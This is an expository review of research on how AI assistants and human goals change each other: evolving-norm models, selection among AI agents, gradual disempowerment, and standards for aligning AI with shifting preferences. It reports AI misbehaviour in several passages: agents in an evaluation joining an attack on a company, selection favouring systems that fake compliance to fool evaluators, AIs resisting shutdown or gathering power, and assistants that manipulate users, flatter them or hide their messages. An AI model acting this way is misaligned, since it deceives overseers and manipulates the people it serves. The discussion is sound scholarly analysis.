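The loop that Tomašev and colleagues study poses a different danger. In their basic model, the assistants have no aims of their own. But an assistant's estimate M of its user's values V is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant pulls her towards values she held in the past.

Their λ is the rate at which the assistant learns from the user, which was α in the minimal model. Their α, which they call "alignment strength", is how strongly the assistant pulls on the user, which was β in the minimal model.

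The new element is E, the values that would serve people best in current conditions. People learn from experience and move towards E at a rate w. If E moves at a constant speed v, and we leave out chance and social influence, the equations for one user and her assistant are

rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M).

Eventually everything moves at speed v, with fixed distances in between. The assistant can keep up only if the gap between it and the user is v/λ. The user has to keep up with E while the assistant pulls her back, and she manages this only at a distance of

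v(α + λ)/(λw)

behind E. Alignment strength affects this distance but not the gap. With the default values λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the formulas give these results.

| Alignment strength α | Gap between user and assistant | User's distance behind E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

As in the minimal model, where human goals could move quickly while the gap looked small, the gap is a poor warning sign. Human goals can fall five times further behind without changing it. Users would not notice the problem either, because their use of the assistant in this model depends on the gap. With the default settings, they rely on the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.02. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They also prove that, in this model, raising a constant alignment strength always makes the user and assistant together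 less well adapted to a steadily changing world.

If the world changes twice as fast, the gap and the user's distance behind E both double, and if it stops changing, both eventually disappear. When conditions change slowly, strong alignment has little downside and offers consistency. In simulations that varied the drift speed, people fell behind when the world changed faster than they could learn, as expected. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a feature of their model, not an insight.

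### Sudden change and human experimentation

The simulations contain 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with values on 60 scales instead of one. They add random variation, influence from neighbours, and occasional sudden changes in E, like those a technological breakthrough might cause. After such a change, populations with stronger alignment took longer to recover. In one run, people with an alignment strength of 0.1 adapted quickly, while those with 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants. Recovery was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, because the assistants then pulled users strongly towards a picture that the assistants rarely updated.

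Strong alignment can dampen experimentation in the same way. Suppose Maria's values and her assistant's picture of them are both at 0, and she tries out a new priority that takes her to 1. The picture is still near 0, so the assistant pulls her back toward it while slowly updating it. Without other influences, this is the minimal model again, and both end up at λ/(α + λ). If λ is 0.1, Maria keeps half of the change when α is 0.1, but only a fifth when α is 0.4.

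Tomašev and colleagues model experimentation as small random changes to people's values. In their simulations, strongly aligned populations needed more of these changes to maintain their utility, a score that falls as people's values move away from E. In weakly aligned populations, frequent changes were mostly noise and lowered the score. The researchers suggest that strong alignment could discourage innovation, and that societies would have to put more effort into experimenting to compensate.

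But random changes are a crude stand-in for innovation, because they have no preferred direction and the simulated people don't keep the ones that work. Under the model's equations, such changes increase the average squared distance between people's values and E, so it is unclear why more of them would help. The calculation for Maria doesn't depend on that finding. It shows that an assistant with an outdated picture of her can undo an experiment, whether or not the experiment was wise.

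### Institutions, filters and developers' values

In the basic model, the world changes at its own pace. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a version in which institutions respond to what people value, as a legislature might. People who lag behind then slow their institutions down, and there is less change for people to adapt to. If κ is the rate at which institutions respond, the speed of change falls from v to

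v/[1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)].

If κ and w are both 0.05 and λ is 0.1, the world changes at half its original speed when assistants exert no pull (α = 0), a third when α = 0.1, and a sixth when α = 0.4. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

In another version, assistants filter what people learn about the world. With the default settings, a user falls 0.08 behind E without the filter, and 0.18 behind if half of what she takes for feedback from her surroundings is really her assistant's picture of her. Such filtering would also weaken a safeguard in Qiu and colleagues' model, where people always keep making their own measurements.

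Developers' values can prevail over those of both groups of users. Suppose one community would do best at +1 and another at −1, while the developer trains every assistant towards 0. At the default rates, if the assistants learn as fast from the developer as from their users, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet. The fixed target makes people more alike but, unlike the constant push in the minimal model, does not move them indefinitely.

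A further version of the basic equations also lets assistants learn from each other, as those at the furniture company do through the shared folder. If they learn from each other much faster than from their users, they become similar even when the users have no contact. Each assistant's picture of its user's values then continues to differ from the user's actual values.

### Objections to the evolving-norms model

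One objection is that the main parameter, α, is named for alignment but measures influence. Tomašev and colleagues assume that a more strongly aligned assistant has more influence on its user, and they use one number for both. They acknowledge that this number could equally be seen as a type of AI influence. They prove that influence towards an outdated picture is harmful in a changing world. An assistant that followed Maria's wishes exactly but had no effect on what she wanted would have an α of zero, although most people would call it well aligned.

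The proposed remedy is an adaptive assistant that responds when its user falls behind the best values for current conditions. It pulls her less towards its picture of her and updates that picture faster. Both adjustments are necessary in the simulation, because an assistant that only reduces its pull keeps the old picture and later pulls her back towards it. But the assistant has to know how far she is from the best values, and that information may not exist, since people disagree about what those values are. The paper concedes that a real system would have to rely on proxy signals. And because the model assumes that norms move in the right direction, an adaptive assistant would reduce its pull just as readily when the new norm was harmful.

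The model also assumes that all users respond to their assistants in the same way and that no new generation replaces the old. Tomašev and colleagues present it as a way to find questions for more realistic simulations and for studies of people. They did not estimate the default rates from observed behaviour, and a step in the model has no fixed length in days or years, so we can't tell from the results whether an assistant that pulled on Maria's values would delay a change of mind by a week or by a decade.

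## Does competition favour AI agents that neglect human goals?

In the minimal model of mutual learning, a constant push on AI goals also shifts human goals for as long as it lasts. Competition can create such a push even if no individual agent changes. Suppose that half of the scheduling assistants in the furniture trade put punctuality first and half put cost first, and that firms' purchases raise the ratio of cost-first to punctuality-first assistants by 10 per cent in every sales cycle. After 24 cycles, about 91 per cent of the assistants put cost first, although no firm set out to change the trade's priorities.

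### Selection without biological reproduction

Selection can act on AI systems, as it does on culture, if they vary, pass on their traits and succeed unequally. AI systems can meet these conditions in several ways. A firm may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same traits. Customers give the next job to the system that finished the last one, and platforms cut off systems that break their rules. Revenue from a popular model pays for the computing power to run more copies of it. In training, developers can keep the instances that scored well for the next round and drop the rest, or train a new model on an old one's output. Lo and Zhao point out that none of this requires an AI system to intend to reproduce.

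Ideas can spread by selection as well. *Interactive Alignment* finds examples in the published investigations of OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, in which agents set up a shared message board and many joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. One early agent misunderstood how its task would be scored and shared its interpretation, which later agents accepted. Another reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its peers were doing it, and continued. A third called it unethical and refused. The agents spread text, and the reports don't suggest that any of them made full copies of itself. Much of the text was about means, such as attack techniques and theories about the scoring.

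### Feral or domesticated?

The best-known early argument that selection will work against people is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* by Dan Hendrycks (2023). Hendrycks argues that competition leads companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to whichever AI systems get results. Systems that deceive people, gather power or resist shutdown may then last longer than those that don't. He adds that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species. Biologists explain much altruism by kinship and reciprocity, but these may lead AI systems to cooperate with each other and leave people out. He argues that people can counteract this tendency by designing the systems' motivations carefully, restricting their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

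Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn of "a new major transition in evolution" in the subtitle of *Evolvable AI*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Biologists use "major transition" for a change in what reproduces or in how it passes on information, such as the origin of multicellular life.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal with *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). He and Simon Friederich had already compared AI systems to domesticated animals in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), an answer to Hendrycks. Dogs are friendlier than wolves because people bred the friendly ones. Developers and customers likewise choose AI systems to suit their own purposes, and they may choose obedience even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. In the subtitle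 of his 2026 reply, Boudry claims only that evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how much control people have over selection, and how long they will keep it, than about what selection would do without that control. Domestication also depends on breeders seeing the trait they are selecting for. This may be harder with AI assistants than with dogs that bite, because a company may never find out which assistants neglect its customers.

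Three models from 2026 make parts of this dispute precise. All three treat human goals as fixed, so they describe how competition might change AI goals but not how human and AI goals change one another.

### The farming game

In *Interactive Alignment*, Sylvain Chassang of Princeton University starts from the feral case, in which AI agents make all the productive decisions and humans control only the agents' initial principles. Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Each barley farmer meets a random hops farmer, and if both agree to trade, they make beer. Each farmer then sends a share of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die every round, and the others fill the vacant places with new farms in proportion to what they invested. Each new farm inherits its parent's principles.

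Helping humans therefore slows a farm's growth. If half of the farms send half of their beer to humans and the other half send none, the farms that send beer make only a third of all investment and win a third of the new places, so their share of all farms shrinks.

Refusing to trade with selfish partners might help, since a farm without a partner makes no beer. But while every farm shares, one that never checks its partners does just as well as one that checks, so the checkers can die out and selfish farms can then spread. A further rule against trading with farms that don't check has the same problem, and Chassang proves that every finite series of such rules fails.

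A rule that refers to itself, allowing trade only with farms that have the same rule, does better. Suppose these "norm enforcers" send a share s of their beer to humans, and selfish farms make up a share u of the population. Each kind can trade only with its own, so an enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − u) on average and a selfish farm invests u. With s = 0.5, the enforcers grow faster as long as fewer than a third of the farms are selfish.

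The same arithmetic shows their weakness. A third of the farms turning selfish is enough to tip a population of enforcers, but more than two thirds must become enforcers to tip a selfish population. If farms occasionally switch type at random, equally often in both directions, the population ends up spending almost all its time in the selfish state. With N farms and very rare switches, the enforcers' long-run share is

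(1 − s)^(N − 1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N − 1)].

For s = 0.5 and only ten farms, that is about 0.2 per cent.

Chassang therefore proposes a pragmatic enforcer, a farm that shares its beer and excludes others only when pragmatic farms form a large enough majority. In a minority, it behaves like a selfish farm, so it is no longer ruined by following its principles. Under suitable conditions, if pragmatic and selfish farms very rarely switch type, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time.

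He also tested four sets of principles, or constitutions, written in ordinary language, on agents that ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. He ran ten simulations per constitution, each with 100 farms and 100 rounds. In every round, 40 farms died and the agents revised their constitutions based on recent results. All four started with the principle of returning at least half of the beer to humans, but the pragmatic one lowered this to 30 per cent when the trading partner made no commitment to share. It also relaxed its trading rules whenever farms had returned less than 40 per cent on average in the previous round.

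| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Units sent to humans | Units produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share of their beer than altruistic enforcers did, but they had much less beer to share because they turned down many trades. Pragmatic enforcers sent humans the most beer, although their lead over each of the other two kinds was only borderline statistically significant (p ≈ 0.05). The share for humans fell under every constitution. By the last 20 rounds it had dropped to about 6 per cent in the first three groups, and it also declined in the pragmatic group, from a higher level.

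Competition may not explain the whole decline. The agents rarely dropped a commitment at once. When they revised their constitutions, they weakened commitments, attached conditions to them or replaced them with notes about seeds. A constitution had room for only ten principles and was also the farm's only memory, so keeping a promise to humans left less room for useful facts. The main comparison has no group that revised its constitutions without competing for land, so it cannot show how much of the decline comes from rewriting alone.

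Outside the simulation, agents would have to know each other's principles and be able to check that others follow them. Production would also have to stay spread over many agents that need one another, because a single large producer that makes its own beer has no trading partner to lose. Pragmatic enforcement also disadvantages people even when it works as intended, because agents serve them least when few other agents do.

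### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao give humans a more active role, as the people who repair AI systems. Copies of a model share weights, data centres and power supplies, so a single failure can hit them all at once. Humans may then first restore the systems that have served them.

The model follows a lineage, which is a set of copies with the same inherited policy, over many cycles of training and deployment. In a normal cycle, a self-directed copy leaves m successors and an aligned copy leaves m(1 − c), where c is the fraction of successors lost by serving humans. With probability p, a shock hits the whole lineage instead. Each copy then leaves h_A successors from the lineage's own repairs, plus h_H more if human repair reaches it. Human repair reaches an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s.

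Suppose that humans never misjudge a copy and that the lineage can't repair itself. A lineage with no aligned copies grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. One with only aligned copies survives every shock but may grow more slowly than necessary in between. Depending on the risk, a mixture can do better than either, and serving humans works like an insurance premium. If humans help only with repairs, the aligned share that maximises long-run growth is

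f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

where r = 2s − 1 measures how strongly human repair favours aligned copies. (Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 as 1.) The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed copies get through human error, and the third subtracts the protection that the lineage provides for itself.

With a 2 per cent risk of a shock and a 10 per cent cost of serving humans, the formula gives these shares.

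| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | Own repair relative to human repair (h_A/h_H) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Dependence on humans is therefore not enough to produce alignment. If humans repair all systems equally (s = 0.5), a lineage that uses resources to keep people healthy and productive gets no more repairs than rivals that don't. Selection favours serving humans only when the lineages that do so get more in return than those that don't.

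Rewards in normal times can achieve more than repairs. If each reward adds a fraction B to a copy's normal yield, and humans target rewards as accurately as repairs, selection favours full alignment whenever rB is at least c. With s = 0.95 and c = 0.1, a reward of about 11 per cent of normal yield is enough.

### How the insurance fails

An AI lineage can put resources into repairing itself. Once a unit of resources protects the lineage more when used for self-repair than when devoted to humans, selection abruptly stops favouring alignment. The same can happen without any new technology if the total amount of repair humans provide is fixed, because each AI system receives less of it as the number of systems grows.

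Humans may also stop targeting. Judging AI systems takes effort, and people who don't make that effort can still benefit from aligned AI. If everyone benefits equally, people who make the effort do worse than those who don't, and targeting dies out. If people who target get an extra benefit, targeting can last, but only when enough people target to make AI systems respond.

Punishing self-direction is an obvious alternative, but it can favour systems that only pretend to comply. In one example from Lo and Zhao, honest compliance reduces a system's successors by 10 per cent, faking compliance by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Evaluators are wrong one time in ten. Honest compliance wins only if systems judged self-directed lose between about 12 and 56 per cent of their successors as a penalty. Openly self-directed systems win if the penalty is weaker, and fakers win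 if it is stronger, because honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake. The example shows a limit to Boudry's comparison, since people who breed for apparent obedience may produce systems that only appear obedient.

Alignment that people establish through control can also fade once control ends. If serving humans puts aligned systems at a 5 per cent disadvantage in each cycle, shocks are rare and humans no longer favour aligned systems, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in 50 cycles, which Lo and Zhao equate to one human generation.

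### When can both populations last?

Even when selection favours some alignment, it may not be enough for people to survive. In the model, aligned AI activity raises the growth of the human population and self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects become stronger as AI systems outnumber people. If the two effects are equally strong and have no upper limit, and AI can outgrow people without their help, people survive in the long run only if more than half of AI activity is aligned. In the best case in the table above, only 20 per cent is aligned.

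Coexistence is stable when the two populations reinforce each other. If more people can do more repairs, human growth makes alignment more valuable to AI lineages, and alignment supports further human growth. Once the aligned share passes the required level, it stays above that level. The process can also run in reverse, and chance may determine the direction. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from the same starting point, and human growth prevailed within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. In the two runs they compare closely, early AI failures helped people by slowing AI's expansion until human repair capacity had grown.

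The danger is smaller if AI can't repair itself at all. When too few people remain to do repairs, AI numbers collapse, which gives people a chance to recover. In the model, this means AI can't drive the human population to zero, but it can still cause severe declines.

Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the parameters are hard to estimate. The mixed strategy loses its advantage if all copies of a lineage act alike in each cycle, and selection then generally favours full alignment or none. Most of the results also assume that selection has already run to completion. In one set of simulations, the AI population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to the favoured mixture. Institutions would probably change many times before then.

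### Copies that inherit a trade-off

Lo and Zhao's model describes only behaviour. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) come closer to addressing goals by studying how agents resolve conflicts between completing a task and following a rule of conduct.

Suppose an assistant receives a request to share a sensitive document. The environment rewards sharing it in 80 per cent of cycles and withholding it in the other 20 per cent. Within a cycle, the environment rewards the same action for every copy of the assistant, and only the copies that took that action produce new ones. An individual copy does best by always sharing, but if every copy does that, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards withholding.

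If a share f of the copies completes the task, and the environment rewards this with probability p, the lineage's average logarithmic growth is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

where m is the number of new copies that each successful copy produces. This is highest when f equals p, so the best lineage shares the document 80 per cent of the time. Each copy is then right only 68 per cent of the time, but the lineage survives every verdict.

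Brennan and colleagues compare three policies. Always completing the task is best in a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer rewards nothing else, but it is fatal among people who sometimes reward restraint. A policy that gives fixed weights to the task and the rule survives, but a valuable enough task can outweigh the rule even where people never approve of breaking it. The third policy learns a separate trade-off for each situation:

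f = (a + k)/(a + b + n).

Here n is the number of times the situation has come up, k is the number of times people rewarded the task, and a and b set the policy's disposition before any experience. Copies inherit the counts. With enough experience, f approaches the rate at which people reward the task, so it approaches zero if they never do. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization.

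Whether the result lasts depends on what the copies encounter next. Suppose that a = b = 1 and that a lineage has met a situation 100 times, with people rewarding the rule every time. If developers then train it in a sandbox that always rewards the task, it takes another 100 exposures before half of the copies break the rule. But an evaluator who checks one copy at each exposure is more likely than not to see a violation within the first 12. If the lineage has ten times as much experience among people, the majority takes ten times as long to change, but the evaluator is more likely than not to see a violation within 37 exposures. An evaluator who checks many copies at each exposure is likely to see one even sooner.

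Forgetting removes most of this protection. A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result will change its choice of action after at most seven sandbox exposures, however long it spent among people. A built-in prohibition can't erode like this, but it also can't adjust if it is mistaken. If people reward the forbidden action 5 per cent of the time, a lineage that never takes it lasts 20 exposures on average.

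Brennan and colleagues also trained five small neural networks, and only one came close to human trade-offs. It learned to predict which action people would reward and kept training on its whole history. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always taking whichever action people rewarded more often. The experiment doesn't show that language models would behave the same way.

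The central result would not hold if each copy served a different customer and was judged separately, because a lineage would no longer risk losing all its copies at once. In the document example, selection would then favour sharing every time. The result also changes if unsuccessful copies can leave some successors.

Another limit is that the lineage learns what people reward, which may differ from what they should value or would approve of on reflection. If the furniture company's planners reward an excuse that misleads customers one time in five, the copies will learn to mislead customers that often. The model also leaves out any influence the assistants have on what the planners reward.

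### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument about dependence to whole societies. Firms have needed workers and customers, states have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures have needed people to carry them on. This dependence has given people influence beyond their votes and purchases, because a state that ruins its taxpayers also weakens itself. If AI systems take over most of the work, the fighting and the thinking, institutions could prosper while serving people less, even if no AI system seizes power.

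AI systems could write stories, offer companionship and make arguments, and they could increasingly be the audience too. This would weaken two limits on harmful culture, because a cultural variant could spread without appealing to people or keeping a human community strong. Change in one institution could also speed up change in another, for example if firms that no longer need workers lobby for laws that suit them.

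The results of Lo and Zhao cast doubt on part of this argument. An institution can need people and still treat them badly, as slave plantations did. On their account, good treatment depends on whether people can give more to the institutions that serve them and less to the rest. The loss of human labour would therefore be most dangerous where workers could previously strike or leave, because it would remove more protection there than where they had no such choice.

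Another objection is that people with reliable AI assistants would see the danger coming and could use them to defend their interests. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that such objections often just move the hard part of the problem elsewhere, for instance by leaving it to future AI systems. His reply is partly convincing, since an assistant can warn Maria about a change in her company without giving her any power to stop it. But neither side has measured how much of institutions' good conduct depends on their need for people, and how much on law, habit and moral conviction.

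### Could competition cure cultural drift?

The economist Robin Hanson worries that cultures now face too little selection. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that the world once had many separate cultures, and that those with harmful norms tended to lose out to others. Cultures are now fewer and more alike, selection between them is weaker, and their norms change quickly. Harmful norms can therefore build up, and Hanson's main example is the fall in birth rates. He thinks competition among AIs could cure this drift toward harmful norms by restoring variety and strong selection.

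But a norm is adaptive, in this sense, if it helps its holders persist and multiply, which need not be good for anyone else. The selfish farms in Chassang's game are very well adapted, but humans get no beer from them. Hanson finds this prospect less troubling than many people do because he regards AIs as a kind of descendant of humanity. People who share his view can count the AIs' success as partly our own, but anyone who wants the goals of living people to matter will find little comfort in it.

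It is also unclear whether such competition would correct the drift in human culture or only the drift among AI agents. Human culture will go on drifting as before unless the norms that succeed among AI agents spread to people. If they do, people will adopt norms that competition has tested only on agents that don't raise children.

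## What should AI be aligned with if human goals keep changing?

Nobody has yet proposed a standard that gives acceptable results in every case. If an AI system serves whatever a person wants now or will want later, it can succeed by changing what she wants. If it serves what she wanted before, or what she would have wanted without its influence, it may block changes she would have good reason to welcome.

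Suppose at 30 Joan wants a quiet life in the town where she grew up. She works short hours at the library, sings in a choir and sees her father every Sunday. Her AI assistant handles her messages and suggests things to read. Over three years it shows her more and more articles about ambitious people, praises her when she takes on extra work, and points out courses and vacancies. At 33 she manages a large team in the capital, works sixty hours a week, and is glad she changed. Suppose also that her goals have changed, not only her beliefs about what she could do.

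### Present, original and later goals

Serving what Joan wants at the moment respects her right to change her mind. But because each of the assistant's suggestions was only a little more ambitious than what she wanted at the time, it could have passed a monthly check against her current wants and still moved her from the library to the capital.

People's present goals are also hard to identify. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case involved harder trade-offs. Some had started to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others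 seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but it can't distinguish the two from people's choices alone.

Serving Joan's original goals would have prevented the gradual shift. It would also protect promises people make because they expect to waver, like Alice's request that her assistant refuse her unhealthy food. The problem is that people also change for good reasons. If a friend had interested Joan in the new career, an assistant bound to her goals at 30 would still be trying to bring her home.

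Aligning an AI with a person's original goals doesn't rule out harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He comes to dislike life as a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows his original ambition.

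The best argument for trusting Joan's later judgement is that by 33 she has lived both lives. But the assistant is partly responsible for her gladness. If it had left her alone, she might be just as glad at 33 that she had stayed. When each life leads people to approve of it, we can't use their later approval to decide which life to choose. An assistant that aims only for later approval may also use any method that produces it.

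### Goals without the AI, and goals on reflection

We could also compare Joan with the person she would have become without the assistant. This isolates the assistant's contribution, but nobody can observe that other Joan. An experiment can estimate the average effect of assistants on a group, but not the effect on one member. The comparison also loses meaning as assistants spread, because even without one, Joan would still have friends and employers who use them.

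The goals Joan would have had without AI are not automatically a good standard either, since advertisers or a domineering parent might have shaped them instead. And if an assistant had to leave her goals exactly as they would have been without it, it could not help her overcome a fear of strangers, even if she asked it to.

The goals Joan would endorse after careful, informed reflection seem more promising, because reflection can remove mistakes and the effects of pressure. A well-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" from 2004, which would have AI pursue roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But the result can depend on the goals Joan has when she starts reflecting. At 30 she might reflect for a month and still prefer the choir, and at 33 she might do the same and prefer the office, without having overlooked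 a fact either time. Someone must also decide how long she reflects and who helps her, and if the assistant helps, it can influence her conclusion.

### The problem as a calculation

Carroll and colleagues put these disagreements into mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a reward, while the action affects which state comes next. The rule for rewards never changes. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The next state and the next θ both depend on what the AI does:

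T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The reward for a step is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can receive different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. Choosing a standard of alignment means choosing which θ to use for each step. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no single way of acting is best under every θ the person could reach.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The original Bob rates this at −100, but the converted Bob rates each further exposure at +100. From the third step, the gains outweigh the initial loss, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him.

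Joan's case works the same way. Suppose that a year of encouragement scores −1 by her quiet-life goals and +2 by her career goals, and that a year without encouragement scores 0 by both. After a year of encouragement she has career goals, and after a year without it she has quiet-life goals. These invented numbers can be used to evaluate three years of encouragement under each of the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare.

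| Standard | Which goals judge each year | Score for encouraging | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has that year | −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 | Encourage |
| Final | Those she ends up with | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Encourage |
| Initial | Those she started with | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | −3 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has that year, but the AI must not alter their course | Not allowed | Leave alone |
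| Myopic | Those she has that year, with no thought for later years | −1 in the first year | Leave alone |
| Privileged | One set chosen in advance as correct | −3 or 6 | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may do worse than without the AI | Not allowed | Leave alone |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, first keeps only the policies that are at least as good as inaction under every set of goals. From these, it selects a policy that no other can beat under one set of goals without doing worse under another. This permits influence that both Joans would welcome, but when they disagree, as here, it may leave the assistant with nothing to do.

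Current training methods resemble some of these standards. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time standard, because people click according to what they want at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to the final standard, because the raters judge each answer after it has influenced them. This can reward the model for flattering them or hiding information.

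Shortening the period over which a system plans can help, but not reliably. An assistant that plans one year ahead leaves Joan alone, while one that plans two years ahead gets −1 + 2 = 1 and encourages her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with one irreversible change of goals: if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a real-time system will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. But systems that plan only one step ahead are prone to clickbait, which gets the next click but loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead would discourage it.

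Carroll and colleagues find that all eight standards either tend towards unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use. The examples show that each standard can fail, but they don't show how often it would or rule out a better one. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem in theory.

The model also combines beliefs and preferences in θ, so it doesn't distinguish a Joan who has learned something from one who has come to care about something else. It can't directly express what she thinks about being influenced, either. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story in an example can reverse our intuitions about it, even if the mathematics stays the same. Bob's conversion looks like manipulation and Joan's might look like growth, although both have the same mathematical structure.

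### A fair process of change

The sums leave out how Joan's goals changed. Suppose two assistants lead her to the same job and leave her equally glad. One hides messages from the choir and shows her only the successes of people who moved away. The other tells her that it is going to suggest more ambitious plans, includes the drawbacks, and stops when she asks it to. We can't distinguish the assistants if we consider only her goals and how well her life satisfies them, but we can if we consider whether the process that changed her goals was fair.

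It is also more practical, because an auditor can check which messages an assistant hid but can't look up what Joan would have wanted without the assistant.

A fair process can still end badly. An honest assistant might persuade Joan to take a job that ruins her health, and someone who judges only the process would have to accept this. People also disagree about what is fair. When a friend praises someone for extra work, it may be ordinary kindness, but the same praise looks different when a product gives it to millions of people. So a process standard probably also needs some limits on outcomes, which brings back part of the disagreement about which goals count.

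### Who chooses the path?

In *Constructive Alignment*, which is partly a reply to Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is not quite right, because it rejects inaction whenever another policy is better for some goals and worse for none. They mainly argue that people who interact with AI will change anyway, so designers should govern the change instead of trying to avoid it.

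They treat alignment as control over a trajectory, the whole sequence of a person's circumstances, preferences and beliefs together with the AI's actions and the design of the interaction. Unlike the DR-MDP, their model keeps beliefs separate from preferences. The AI tries to improve the person's estimated well-being over the trajectory, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** Her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values should not conflict too much over time.
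- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end, she should not judge that a readily available alternative would have been better.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where a baseline would have taken them.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

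Joan's assistant easily passes the test of reflective endorsement, because Kanwal and Tran apply the test using the person's final preferences. The other constraints therefore have to rule out an assistant that manufactured her approval. Epistemic integrity would rule out one that misled her about life in the capital.

Bounded influence is harder to apply. Suppose we could measure Joan's goals on a scale from 0 (quiet life) to 1 (career), and that she would have stayed at 0 under the baseline. If the assistant moves her by 0.1 a year for five years, her distance from the baseline each year is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Kanwal and Tran add these up and compare the total, 1.5, with a budget. If she then stays at 0.5, every further year adds another 0.5, so a lasting change will eventually exceed any fixed budget, even if the assistant stopped influencing her long ago. They also set a limit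 for each step, meant to control the speed of change. As written, it limits how far she is from the baseline at any time, so a slow change can exceed it too.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to choose the baseline, the budget, the date of the final judgement and the estimate of well-being, and acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements. The company that builds the assistant would probably make them by default. The baseline matters most. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor, and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. Suppose Joan wants to stay in town because her family always told her that women don't leave. The equations could be used by a designer who thinks her goal needs correcting or by one who thinks it is hers to keep.

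Joan has the strongest claim to choose, since it is her life. But if she fixes the limits at 30, they have the same weakness as her original goals, and if she can change them at any time, the assistant can influence those changes too. Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset one's goals as part of being in control. At a minimum, Joan should be able to see where the assistant is leading her, refuse, and turn back later. A company that chooses the path for her, even with good intentions, is deciding what kind of person she should become.

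### When is it rational to change one's values?

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why Joan could not have worked out the answer at 30. Some experiences teach us things we can't know beforehand and change what we care about. Having a child is Paul's best-known example. Joan could read about demanding careers, but she couldn't fully know what such a life would be like for her, or judge it by the values it would give her. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they choose partly to discover who they will become.

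Her argument counts against assistants that hold people to their present values. Tomašev and colleagues draw on it to warn that such assistants might prevent the experiences through which people grow. But it doesn't show that an assistant may choose such an experience for someone, because Joan can decide to find out what a new life is like only if she knows that she is deciding.

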